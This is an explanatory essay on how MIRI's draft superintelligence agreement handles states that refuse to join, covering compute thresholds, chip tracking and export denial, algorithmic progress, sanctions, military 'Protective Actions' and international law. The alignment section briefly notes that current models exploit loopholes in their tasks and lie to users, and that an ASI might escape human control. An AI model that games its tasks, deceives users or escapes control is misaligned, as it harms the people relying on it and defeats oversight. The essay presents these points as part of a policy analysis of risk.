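# How MIRI's draft superintelligence treaty treats states that refuse to join

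## The draft agreement and the problem of the state that stays out

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that would far exceed human ability at every cognitive task. Several companies say they aim to build it. Some researchers fear that an ASI pursuing aims its makers did not intend would escape human control and kill everyone. One proposed response is an international agreement under which states stop working towards ASI until they know how to build it safely. As with earlier arms control agreements, some states may refuse to join. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining it, and North Korea did so after leaving it.

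The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, founded in 2000. It turned towards policy in 2023, after years of technical research on AI safety. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written by four members of its Technical Governance Team, sets out a possible agreement in fifteen articles, each with a commentary. They offer it as an example for negotiators to rework, call its numbers guesses, and concede that the political will to adopt it does not yet exist.

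### From treaty to agreement

The draft agreement began as a companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published in September 2025. The book argues that ASI built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. Its website carries an early version of the agreement's articles, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The four authors announced their reworked version on 18 November 2025, and a week later MIRI published a post on holdouts, *Would ASI development in non-party states undermine a nonproliferation agreement?* MIRI's *Summary*, an article-by-article digest, came out in May 2026. On 15 July 2026 Scher and colleagues published the main paper, without the agreement's articles, in the proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

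The clauses on non-parties (states that never joined, or that joined and withdrew) are almost word for word the same in the website treaty and the later draft, but the way the agreement is governed changed a great deal. Under the website treaty, every party had a vote in a Conference of the Parties, and a fifteen-seat council approved inspections by majority. In the later draft, an Executive Council runs everything. Its only members initially are the United States and China, which decide by consensus and can amend the agreement without anyone else's consent. They also pay for its regular budget, which the website treaty had divided among all the parties. Joining would therefore cost a state less under the later draft, but the state would have much less say in how the agreement is run.

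The agreement works mainly by limiting computation. Training an AI model takes a vast number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) on specialised chips. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the Strict Threshold. Runs between 10^22 FLOP, the Monitored Threshold, and 10^24 FLOP require monitoring and written approval from on-site US and Chinese inspectors, while smaller runs need no permission. Models that predate the agreement may receive at most 10^23 FLOP of further training. Parties must keep any set of chips with more capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s, about $500,000 worth in 2025, in declared and monitored facilities. Because better algorithms get more out of the same computation, parties also restrict research that would materially advance towards ASI or undermine verification. The Coalition Technical Body (CTB) tracks the chips, coordinates inspections and updates the technical limits,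 subject to a veto by either member of the Council.

These limits are below the frontier of 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10^24 by the middle of that year. Under Article II, unauthorised development beyond the limits is presumed to be an attempt to create ASI, whatever the developer intends. If a non-party kept training models of the sort that many companies trained in 2025, the coalition (all the parties together) would therefore treat it as trying to build a superintelligence.

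### The halt and its rivals

Two of the draft's authors had already made the case for a halt. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compared four courses that governments might take. In the one they favour, Off Switch and Halt, states first build the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, and later use them. In a US National Project, the American government races to build advanced AI and to control its development worldwide. Light-Touch leaves most decisions to the companies, much as now. Under Threat of Sabotage, states keep one another's progress slow by attacking rival projects or threatening to. Barnett and Scher rated each course on four dangers:

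| Course | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

"Lock-in" means that the world gets stuck with bad values or institutions, such as a permanent global dictatorship. The ratings are the authors' own judgements, and a reader who thinks loss of control is unlikely would fill in the first column differently. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the paper adds that if a halt is not yet politically possible, governments should begin with the off switch.

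The draft agreement combines the halt with the threat of sabotage, which the table treats as alternatives. Its parties consent to stop development and accept inspections, but a holdout that persists faces sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military force. Barnett and Scher thought a regime based on the threat of sabotage would be stable only if states can see into each other's projects and disrupt them, and they rated its risk of war as high. A halt that some states refuse to join carries some of that risk.

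### Why one holdout is enough

The reasoning behind this hard line has three steps:

1. ASI built anywhere endangers everyone.
2. If only the leading states halt, others will catch up with them and carry on.
3. So a halt must also stop ASI development in states that have not joined.

The claim of universal danger depends on a view about alignment, the problem of giving AI systems goals compatible with human interests. A modern model's behaviour comes from training, which adjusts hundreds of billions of numerical weights or more, and nobody can read a goal off those weights or edit one into them. Scher and colleagues point out that existing models already exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts to prevent it, and they expect harder problems to appear only once systems are too capable for humans to recover from a mistake. They therefore call a single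 ASI made by a non-signatory "comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange". Four states have acquired nuclear weapons outside the NPT, and a similar record would count as failure for a treaty on ASI.

Many researchers think alignment is more tractable than this. In a 2023 survey of people who publish at leading AI conferences, most respondents gave less than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks, though 38% gave a chance of at least 10%. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%. Some people at AI companies also hope to hand alignment research to AI systems, which might make a short pause sufficient. Scher and colleagues answer that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem or too untrustworthy to be given it, and that a 10%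 chance of extinction would be intolerable in any other field.

That answer is a good argument for caution, but it is a weaker guide to what holdouts will do, since a government that puts the danger at 10% and expects military supremacy if it succeeds may decide to gamble. Still, the claim that everyone is at risk doesn't depend on MIRI's pessimism. A holdout that built an ASI and kept it under control might hold decisive power over every other state, and Barnett and Scher think that fear of this alone might lead governments to sabotage rival projects.

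Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both halted but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest actor would catch up, "likely in a couple of years". An actor that caught up would still have to get from there to ASI, and Scher and colleagues grant that they do not know how far that is. They do not count on that gap for safety, because nobody can reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear. Once AI systems can do AI research themselves, the remaining progress to ASI might take months or a few years.

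Both figures also assume that the follower has plenty of chips. In its post on non-parties, MIRI argues that a state without many chips could not train frontier models in any reasonable time, and would need many years of research to compensate with better algorithms. The couple of years is best read as the time the coalition would have if it did nothing about non-parties.

The conclusion that a halt must reach non-parties raises another objection. If a halt needs every country to join, it may never start, because no government will give up its lead only to watch a less careful one overtake it. MIRI replies that the agreement can work without universal membership. This is compatible with Scher and colleagues' statement that a halt "must extend to all countries", because the draft requires only some states to join, though it requires that no state be able to build ASI. MIRI expects that the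 United States and China, acting together, could bring in nearly all the others and suppress ASI development in the rest. This is a forecast about diplomacy more than a finding, and it is based on the two countries' geopolitical weight and their lead in AI.

A state can also cooperate without signing the agreement, and one that does so is not a holdout in practice. Taiwan, which produces most of the world's AI chips, is not a party to the NPT, but it accepts nuclear inspections and considers itself bound by the treaty's principles. Scher and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for AI.

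Others would let ASI development abroad continue and invest in defences. The authors object that some technologies, perhaps including biological weapons, favour the attacker, and that even if defence eventually wins, there may be a dangerous period before it does. An ASI might also invent weapons that no one has thought to defend against.

### Harm short of superintelligence

A state that stays out can cause trouble even if it is nowhere near building ASI, most obviously by adding to the coalition's surveillance work. MIRI notes that the coalition must monitor even harmless non-parties, and that the burden is heaviest at the start, when there are many states to monitor and few to share the work. Small countries have the most reason to avoid this burden because they have small economies and little intelligence capacity of their own.

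Non-parties also give members somewhere to cheat. A party could move forbidden research to a country with no inspectors, and even the suspicion of this would erode the trust the agreement depends on. Researchers might also move on their own. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work, so a handful of them leaving could significantly strengthen a small programme abroad.

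Non-parties that went on improving algorithms and hardware would also steadily reduce the size of the cluster that the coalition has to find. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22, the level below which the draft requires no monitoring, in a little over four years. MIRI published an analysis in December 2025 suggesting that "catch-up" progress might be as fast as sixtyfold a year, which would shorten the four years to about fourteen months. These rates reflect the work of a large research community with abundant chips, and a lone holdout would surely be slower. A more capable model developed outside the coalition could also be dangerous to run, even if nobody trained anything further.

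Companies in non-party states would not bear the costs of compliance, so they could undercut companies in member states, which would then lobby their governments to stay out of the agreement. The companies outside also have an incentive to lobby against joining, because they would make enormous profits if they pushed close to ASI and succeeded, but would not pay for the damage if they failed.

The most serious of these harms is a chain of defections. If one state believes it can build ASI before anyone stops it, and tries to, others would probably attempt sabotage. But a party that has its own chips and doubts that the sabotage will succeed may abandon the agreement and join the race. A single project could therefore undo the halt without producing a superintelligence. MIRI describes how each of these harms would come about but doesn't estimate their size, which would vary enormously from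 one non-party to another. A poor country with no data centres would mostly just require some surveillance by the coalition, while one with large stocks of chips could set off the whole chain of defections.

### What Article I requires, and of whom

The draft's opening article covers non-parties. Each party undertakes not to develop ASI and to prevent anyone in its jurisdiction from doing so. Each party also "assists, or does not impede, reasonable measures by other Parties" to dissuade and prevent ASI development in non-party states. Scher and colleagues intend this to be stronger than the corresponding article of the NPT, under which states with nuclear weapons promise not to help others get them. Besides refusing to help a non-party develop ASI, a party to the draft must at least stand aside while others try to stop that state.

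The clause also requires parties only to stand aside, since the word "or" lets each one choose between helping and not obstructing. MIRI's summary confirms that signatories have no duty to enforce the ban on non-signatories. Similarly, Article X encourages parties to help detect dangerous AI work in non-party countries but does not oblige them to. A hundred states could satisfy both provisions while two or three of them did all the work. Article I also does not define "reasonable", although a party's duty not to obstruct covers only reasonable measures.

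These obligations bind only the parties. Another, more strongly worded sentence of Article I allows only parties to own or operate AI chips that could lead to ASI if unsupervised. Although it reads as a ban on non-parties, the draft does not oblige a state that has not signed to give up any chips. The sentence has force only to the extent that the parties can prevent such a state from obtaining them.

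## Chip consolidation and the denial of chips to non-parties

The draft tries to keep AI chips from non-parties mainly through Article VI, which controls chip production and exports. Articles V and VII cover the storage and use of chips and bind only the parties, so a non-party has no duty to declare its chips or admit inspectors. These two articles affect non-parties only indirectly, by making it harder for anyone to divert chips from member states and for outsiders to misuse chips they rent there.

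### Consolidation inside the coalition

Article V gives each party 120 days from the agreement's entry into force to find every set of chips above the 16-H100 limit (a "covered chip cluster") on its territory and bring it into a declared facility. By the same deadline, the party must give the CTB a register of the clusters' locations, chips and connections, and update it at least every 90 days after that. Owners keep their chips and can still run existing models on them. Large data centres can stay where they are, but the owner of a small cluster may have to move it to a bigger facility and use it remotely.

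A party that wants to move chips must give 14 days' notice, wait for the CTB's approval and let inspectors watch. Broken chips count as working until the CTB certifies their destruction, so a party cannot report working chips as broken and pass them to someone else. Article VII also requires continuous monitoring of what the chips are doing, through resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of declared computations. If the CTB cannot tell whether chips are doing forbidden work, the party must switch them off.

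*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), which MIRI researchers wrote before the draft treaty, compared two ways to confirm where chips are. Physical inspections could begin at once but need access to data centres, while features built into the chips would report their location remotely. The draft starts with inspections because Scher and colleagues think owners could bypass the security on current chips. They expected robust built-in monitoring to take another two to five years.

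Work since then has been fairly encouraging. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judged that states could verify compliance with rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort, including building special-purpose hardware and a data centre that both sides have checked. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper from MIRI's team, proposes a system that states could fit quickly to existing data centres. In other 2026 papers, MIRI researchers built a classifier that detects training from a chip's memory use and power consumption, without reading its data, and showed that a verifier can reproduce a model's outputs exactly, even on different hardware. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic, arguing that on-site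 inspectors with simple techniques could make unapproved training extremely difficult to hide. But all these methods need some access to the data centre, so they would not work on chips inside a holdout.

### What the parties may not sell

Under Article VI, the CTB follows each new AI chip from fabrication to installation in a declared facility. A plant that it cannot monitor must stop making AI chips. Parties can normally sell chips to one another, but selling chipmaking equipment, even to another party, requires the consent of both the United States and China, because a state might build up a chip industry while it is a party and then leave. Sales of chips or equipment to non-parties face a presumption of denial.

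The controls extend well beyond AI chips. Parties may sell other advanced chips to non-parties only if the CTB authorises and tracks the sale. "Advanced" means made on a 28-nanometre process or finer. Manufacturers introduced that process around 2011, and the definition covers the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. Article VI sets no presumption for or against these sales and does not specify whether a chip inside a finished phone counts. The CTB could therefore allow most ordinary trade or cut a holdout off from modern electronics. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent CoCom, the Cold War committee through which Western states restricted exports, including semiconductors, to the Communist bloc.

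### Who controls the supply

Denial is more plausible for AI chips than for most goods because so few companies can make them. Nvidia designs the vast majority, and TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to print them. Two South Korean companies and one American company dominate the high-bandwidth memory market. MIRI concludes that if the United States, China and their close allies all joined, it would be virtually impossible for an outside country to produce state-of-the-art AI hardware. Barnett adds in *The Closing Window* (2026) that tracking new production looks considerably easier than finding chips already sold.

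Much of this production takes place in Taiwan, which may never formally become a party. Scher and colleagues propose that Taiwan accept routine and challenge inspections under an arrangement modelled on its nuclear inspections. Article VI would also need an exception, which they do not mention, because it presumes denial of sales to "non-Party States or entities outside a Party State". As written, that includes ASML's sales to TSMC unless Taiwan counts as part of China, a question negotiators are unlikely to want to settle in an agreement about chips.

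China matters even more because it already produces some notable AI chips and is trying to replicate each step of the supply chain, though MIRI says this is going slowly. Its factories would be monitored if it joined the treaty, but if it refused, denying it chips might slow it down and couldn't cut off its supply of chips.

Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China despite American export controls. The draft's system would be tighter than those controls, since the CTB would track every new chip to its destination and China would help enforce the rules. But a small holdout needs far fewer chips than China. One per cent of the lower estimate is 1,000 H100s, enough to complete a training run at the Strict Threshold in twelve days.

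Most AI chips are in American data centres, so the coalition would start with control of most of the world's stock. Barnett warns, however, that the number in smaller countries is growing rapidly. The danger comes from the absolute number of chips a holdout has, which can rise even while its share of the world total falls.

### Renting chips from abroad

Under Article VI, a non-party can still rent chips located in a member state over the internet. Scher and colleagues accept this because the CTB would monitor those chips and could detect forbidden training. They add that the parties could, if necessary, ban such rentals or even deny non-parties access to AI models run by companies in member states.

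The United States has already moved in this direction. On 19 November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced a rule on remote access to advanced chips. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. Because of the risk of diversion, it also requires licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American buyers. BIS (2026) says the rule aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions.

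Early reports suggest that losing access to rented chips slows the release of new models. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas computing entirely. That would slow its releases but not stop them. *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (The News International, 2026) attributes the delay of another Chinese model, Z.AI's GLM-5.5, partly to the new rule and partly to American companies' measures against distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Both articles appeared a week after the rule took effect, so they are better evidence of what companies expect than of what the rule has done. The role of distillation suggests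 that a coalition serious about denial would have to consider access to models as well as to chips.

### The chips a holdout already has

Export controls do nothing about chips that a state bought before they began. How much these matter follows from the draft's own arithmetic. Scher and colleagues assume training in FP8, an 8-bit number format in which an H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations per second, and they assume that developers achieve half of that in practice. Each chip then contributes about 10^15 FLOP per second, which gives the following times:

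| H100s in the cluster | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Registration date in Appendix D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

The draft's limit of 16 H100s for unmonitored clusters makes sense on these figures, because a single cluster of that size would need two years to reach the Strict Threshold. But a state that refuses to join isn't bound by that limit. Almost any government could afford 1,000 H100s, which would have cost about $30 million in 2025. With that many, it could perform roughly 3 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, ten times the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3.

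MIRI points out that chips wear out and become obsolete, so a non-party's stock would gradually shrink. But AI chips usually last a few years, and the table shows how much a state could do in that time. Barnett warns that states may also stockpile chips in anticipation of a ban, and that widespread proliferation might be effectively irreversible.

The last column of the table shows when the parties should have registered their own clusters under Appendix D, the draft's plan for locating chips. These dates conflict with Article V, which allows 120 days for clusters of every size. Under Appendix D, owners report all covered clusters to their governments by day 100, but governments have two years to track down those of between 16 and 100 H100s. A cluster of just under 100 H100s that went unnoticed for the full two years could perform about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues mention staged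 deadlines as an alternative to Article V's single deadline, and negotiators would have to choose between them.

Finding chips in a holdout is harder. Intelligence services can probably locate data centres of around 10,000 H100s from outside by their size and power consumption. To find smaller ones, the draft relies heavily on domestic authorities, who can demand records, question technicians and search buildings. A holdout's authorities will not help, so the coalition has only sellers' records and its own spies. Clusters of about 1,000 to 10,000 H100s are therefore the most worrying, because they may be too small to find reliably from outside but could train a model past the Strict Threshold in under two weeks.

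Spreading training over several sites makes the problem worse. Robi Rahman of MIRI simulated training on many linked clusters, each too small to require monitoring, and found that developers could exceed every existing or proposed threshold this way. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need just under $4 billion of hardware, which a determined state could afford. Rahman recommends chip tracking, whistleblower programmes and limits on unregistered hardware, but the coalition could apply these fully only within its own territory.

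### Better algorithms

Chip denial will become less effective over time if algorithms keep improving. At the draft's rate of threefold a year, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10^21 after five years, which 16 H100s could perform in three days. At sixtyfold a year, the top of the range that Barnett cites, after one year the same 16 chips could train the model in under two weeks.

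MIRI replies that a state short of chips would need many years of research to make up for the shortage. This is more convincing if algorithmic progress itself requires a lot of computing power, and some evidence suggests that it does. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this estimate by removing individual improvements from small models and measuring how much more computation the models then needed to reach the same performance. At small scales, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain, even after adding estimates for improvements they had not tested.

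Most of the remaining gain came from improvements that help more at larger scales. The main one was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to the transformer, the basis of modern language models. The transformer needed about 1/8 of the computation an LSTM did at a modest level of performance, 1/29 at a more demanding level, and about 1/77 at the scale of training in 2017. If future improvements follow this pattern, a state with few chips will gain much less from them than the threefold trend suggests.

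*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a simple model of how this could happen. Economists usually assume that C = A × T, where C is an AI system's capability, A is the quality of its algorithms and T is the computation used to train it. A state with a fixed T can then progress indefinitely by raising A. In an extreme alternative, better algorithms help only until A equals T, after which capability stays at T². Under that assumption, a holdout that could not get more chips would eventually reach that limit.

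This evidence supports MIRI's reply only up to a point. The largest model that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters. A week on 16 H100s would allow a far larger run, so a holdout could work well above their "small scale". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also suggests that developers may have found algorithms suited to large scales because they were scaling up. A state with few chips would have good reason to look for algorithms suited to small scales. An article from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes Chinese researchers as very inventive despite having far less computing power than their American rivals, though they still have far more than most potential holdouts would.

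A holdout's progress would also depend on what it could learn from others. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that developers with little computing power may fall behind if the leaders keep their advances secret, but still catch up in the long run as long as some progress is shared. The draft's ban on publishing restricted research therefore supports the denial of chips, since it would force a holdout to make more discoveries itself. That could well take many years for a state with a few dozen chips and a handful of researchers, though a state with thousands of chips and a strong research community would need much less time.

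### Models that anyone can download

MIRI's reply also assumes that people do the research. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that existing models could substantially advance ASI just by being run, so they designed the draft mainly to control training. The assumption that people do the research is now much weaker, because by late 2026 AI was doing a growing share of it at leading AI companies. That July, according to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of such companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

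Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips for training but only a few to run. The leading open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, take up about 1,000 gigabytes. The draft allows an unmonitored cluster up to 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so one of these models would fit on hardware that even a party need not declare. A holdout with 1,000 H100s could also train the model further. It could reach the parties' limit of 10^23 FLOP for such training in little more than a day and then continue past it.

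How far this undermines denial depends on how good the downloadable models are at research and how many chips the research needs. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, and a state with few chips can run fewer copies and test fewer ideas than a large company. Under the extreme model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the holdout's limited hardware would soon constrain progress even if automated research produced a leap in algorithms. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by contrast, estimates a roughly even chance that automated research would produce accelerating progress without more hardware. If that happened, a fixed stock of chips would constrain a holdout much less.

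Scher and colleagues acknowledged that if developers trained a model able to automate much of AI research before the agreement began, states would have to control the running of models as well as their training. Barnett thinks this would mean monitoring even small clusters, which might be prohibitively difficult, and that states cannot verify that every copy has been deleted. Once a holdout has downloaded such a model, denying the holdout more chips can limit the number of copies it runs and the size of its experiments, but cannot take the model away.

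## The steps from sanctions to force, and their legality

If a holdout already has enough chips to be dangerous, the coalition must persuade or force it to stop. The draft begins with surveillance of non-parties, which Article X encourages but does not require. Scher and colleagues made surveillance optional because they think fear of ASI already gives every state a strong reason to watch for it.

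Parties may not conceal their AI activities from one another's surveillance, and they must open a suspected site within 24 hours of the Executive Council calling for an inspection. A non-party has neither duty and can refuse the Council's requests for information. Article X also offers asylum to anyone who reports activities that pose a serious risk of human extinction, and to their family. An engineer who fled a non-party and reported such activities there would qualify.

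### From sanctions to force

Article XII lists the milder measures that normally come next: trade restrictions or economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these fail, a party may take Protective Actions. It may sabotage AI development through cyber operations, seize chip clusters, disable facilities or destroy AI hardware by military force. The article does not rank these actions, so a party could go straight from sanctions to an airstrike if the strike was necessary and proportionate.

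The draft sets these conditions:

- The acting party must have credible evidence that a state or other actor is working towards ASI or imminently intends to.
- The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort.
- The party may not use it as a pretext for regime change, taking territory or resources, or wider military aims.
- The party must publish a statement of what it is targeting, why, and when it will stop, though it may delay this for security reasons.
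- The party must stop once the coalition certifies that the activities have ended, once the target has verifiably surrendered or destroyed its chips, or once the party itself decides that the threat has passed.
- The Executive Council reviews the action afterwards.

Similar treaties usually leave force implicit. Scher and colleagues mention it explicitly because they think that the agreement depends on deterrence and that a clear threat deters better than a vague one. They are thinking especially of governments that wrongly see ASI as a prize. Mentioning force in the text also lets the draft limit its use.

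MIRI's summary is worded more cautiously than Article XII. In the summary, the agreement "acknowledges the right of states" to conduct narrow military operations, whereas Article XII "authorizes" them. The parties can use a right they already have against anyone, but they cannot create a right to attack an outsider by agreeing on one among themselves.

### Who decides

A party does not need the Council's approval before it acts. Scher and colleagues hope that parties will wait for a ruling, so they made the dispute procedure in Article XI fast. A party accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. But they accept that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it believes its security requires.

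The later review offers little protection against the two most powerful members. The Council decides by consensus, and the draft does not require a member to step aside when the Council reviews that member's conduct. The United States or China could therefore block a finding against itself or a friendly state. The UN Charter partly addresses this problem by requiring a state that is party to a dispute to abstain when the Security Council votes on settling it peacefully. But in a council of two, the same rule would make each member the sole judge of the other, which neither is likely to accept.

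Only parties can use the dispute procedure, including to complain about misuse of Protective Actions. A non-party that lost a data centre because of faulty intelligence would have to find a party willing to complain for it. Article 35 of the UN Charter lets a state outside the UN bring a dispute to the Security Council if it accepts the Charter's duties of peaceful settlement for that dispute. The draft could similarly let a non-party contest the evidence against it if it admits inspectors.

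Parties also promise not to treat a measured Protective Action as a provocation and not to answer it with reprisals or sanctions. The targeted holdout and its allies outside the coalition have made no such promise. A party that has a defence pact with the holdout would have to break one commitment or the other.

### What counts as a violation

Under Article II's presumption, even an ordinary model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP could trigger the use of force. The presumption may also cover training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, because Article IV requires approval for those and a non-party would be unlikely to ask for it. The draft does not specify whether a non-party could rebut the presumption by showing that its model was harmless.

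Article XII expressly includes non-parties, but it permits Protective Actions only against activities "in violation of" Article I or various later articles. A non-party has never accepted those articles, so it cannot violate them, and Article XII, read literally, permits nothing against it. The parties would presumably read Article XII as covering anything that would be a violation if a party did it. That would settle what they have agreed among themselves, but it would not put a non-party in breach of any obligation. The annotated treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website came with a warning that its authors were "not well-versed in international law", and Scher and colleagues expect experts to review the later draft.

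Article XV already has better wording. It allows Protective Actions against a state that has withdrawn if there is credible evidence of "activities aimed at ASI development or deployment", and it does not mention a violation. Negotiators could apply this wording to all non-parties. They could also limit the presumption so that crossing 10^24 FLOP would justify sanctions and a demand for inspection, but force would require further evidence of an ASI project.

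### A holdout with 5,000 chips

Suppose a holdout has 5,000 H100-equivalents, which would have cost about $160 million in 2025. Intelligence services can probably find a cluster twice that size from outside. At the training speed the draft assumes, the holdout would pass 10^22 FLOP in 34 minutes, 10^24 in 2.3 days, 10^25 in 23 days and 10^26 in 234 days.

Sanctions do not always work, and when they do, they take much longer than the training run to the Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, after more than eight years of Security Council sanctions. Even the five days that Article XI gives a party to explain itself are longer than the run. If the coalition waits until it detects such a run, measures short of force will not stop the holdout from crossing the threshold.

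Article XII therefore lets parties skip those measures in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". But on these figures, almost any run past the threshold is time-sensitive, so parties could use the exception in nearly every case, and force would no longer be a last resort.

Whether a run is an emergency depends on how far past the threshold the danger begins. Dozens of models had passed 10^24 FLOP by 2025, and none was an ASI. If only much larger runs are dangerous, the coalition would have weeks or months to demand an inspection or attempt sabotage, though that is still too little time for sanctions to change a government's mind. This argument is weaker than it was in 2025, because better algorithms and AI systems that do research can produce more capable models with the same computation. Negotiators could narrow the exception by requiring evidence about what the holdout is training.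 The coalition could also gain time by starting sanctions when a holdout assembles a large cluster rather than when it begins a run.

### Leaving the agreement

Article XV allows a party to withdraw if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, wording common in arms control treaties. The party must give 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the NPT. During that year it must either transfer its covered chip clusters and chipmaking equipment to control approved by the Executive Council or make them permanently inoperable. After leaving, it remains exposed to Protective Actions. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these demands go beyond the precedents they found. They also mention stronger barriers they left out, such as switches that let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips.

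A government that wanted to build ASI would probably keep its chips. It would then be breaking the agreement while still a party, so the problem with "in violation of" would not arise.

Once the year is over, the coalition would have a better legal argument against a former party than against a state that never joined. Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, withdrawal ends a state's obligations unless the treaty provides otherwise. Article XV of the draft does provide otherwise, so the coalition could argue that the state consented in advance to remain subject to enforcement after leaving. There is some precedent for such consent, since members of the African Union have accepted its right to intervene in a member state in cases of genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. Whether a state can later revoke this kind of consent is disputed.

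### States that never consented

In 2026, Koh and Walton's *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* called for urgent legal efforts to regulate AI, and *Pacta sunt servanda...ab AI?*, on the blog Future of Citizenship, asked how international law applies to using force to stop rogue AI. The legal analysis for a state that refuses to join the treaty starts with the law of treaties.

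Article 34 of the Vienna Convention provides that a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without its consent. The United States has never ratified the convention but accepts much of it as customary law. The next four articles set out how a treaty can nevertheless affect an outsider:

- Under Article 35, a third state takes on an obligation only if it accepts it expressly in writing. A state could accept inspections this way without joining the draft.
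- Under Article 36, the law presumes that a third state assents to a right. The parties could therefore give holdouts a right to a hearing without needing their signatures.
- Under Article 37, an obligation that a third state has accepted normally ends or changes only if both it and the parties agree.
- Under Article 38, a rule in a treaty can bind third states if it becomes customary law.

A ban on ASI could become customary law if states generally followed it and regarded it as legally binding. But a state that persistently objects while a custom is forming is usually exempt from it, and a holdout would probably have objected from the start.

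The lack of consent matters much less for the milder measures than for force:

| Measure | Usual legal position without the target's consent or a Security Council resolution |
|---|---|
| Refusing trade or visas | Lawful unless another treaty forbids it |
| Freezing a state's assets | Disputed, especially for central bank reserves |
| Cyber sabotage | Often unlawful, and probably a use of force if it destroys equipment |
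| Seizing chips at sea | Normally requires the consent of the ship's flag state |
| Seizing or bombing chips on the target's territory | Unlawful except in self-defence |

### Self-defence before an attack

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans the threat or use of force against another state, and Article 103 gives the Charter priority over other treaties. In Article XII of the draft, the parties agree not to regard an attack on a holdout as aggression, but under the Charter this agreement cannot make the attack lawful. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that threatening an unlawful attack is also unlawful, so the draft's threat of force to deter holdouts has the same legal problem.

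The draft relies on the exception for self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. According to Article XII of the draft, threats from ASI are so large and fast that self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions". Article 51, however, preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many states and lawyers extend this to an imminent attack, but far fewer extend it to a danger that might develop later. The traditional test comes from a dispute over the 1837 British raid on the American steamer *Caroline*. It requires a need for self-defence that is "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The danger from a holdout that might be years away from ASI does not meet that test.

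A further objection is that there may be no armed attack. MIRI mainly fears that a holdout would lose control of its ASI, which would be an accident rather than an armed attack, however many people it killed. The coalition would have a better claim to self-defense if it had evidence that the holdout intended to use ASI as a weapon.

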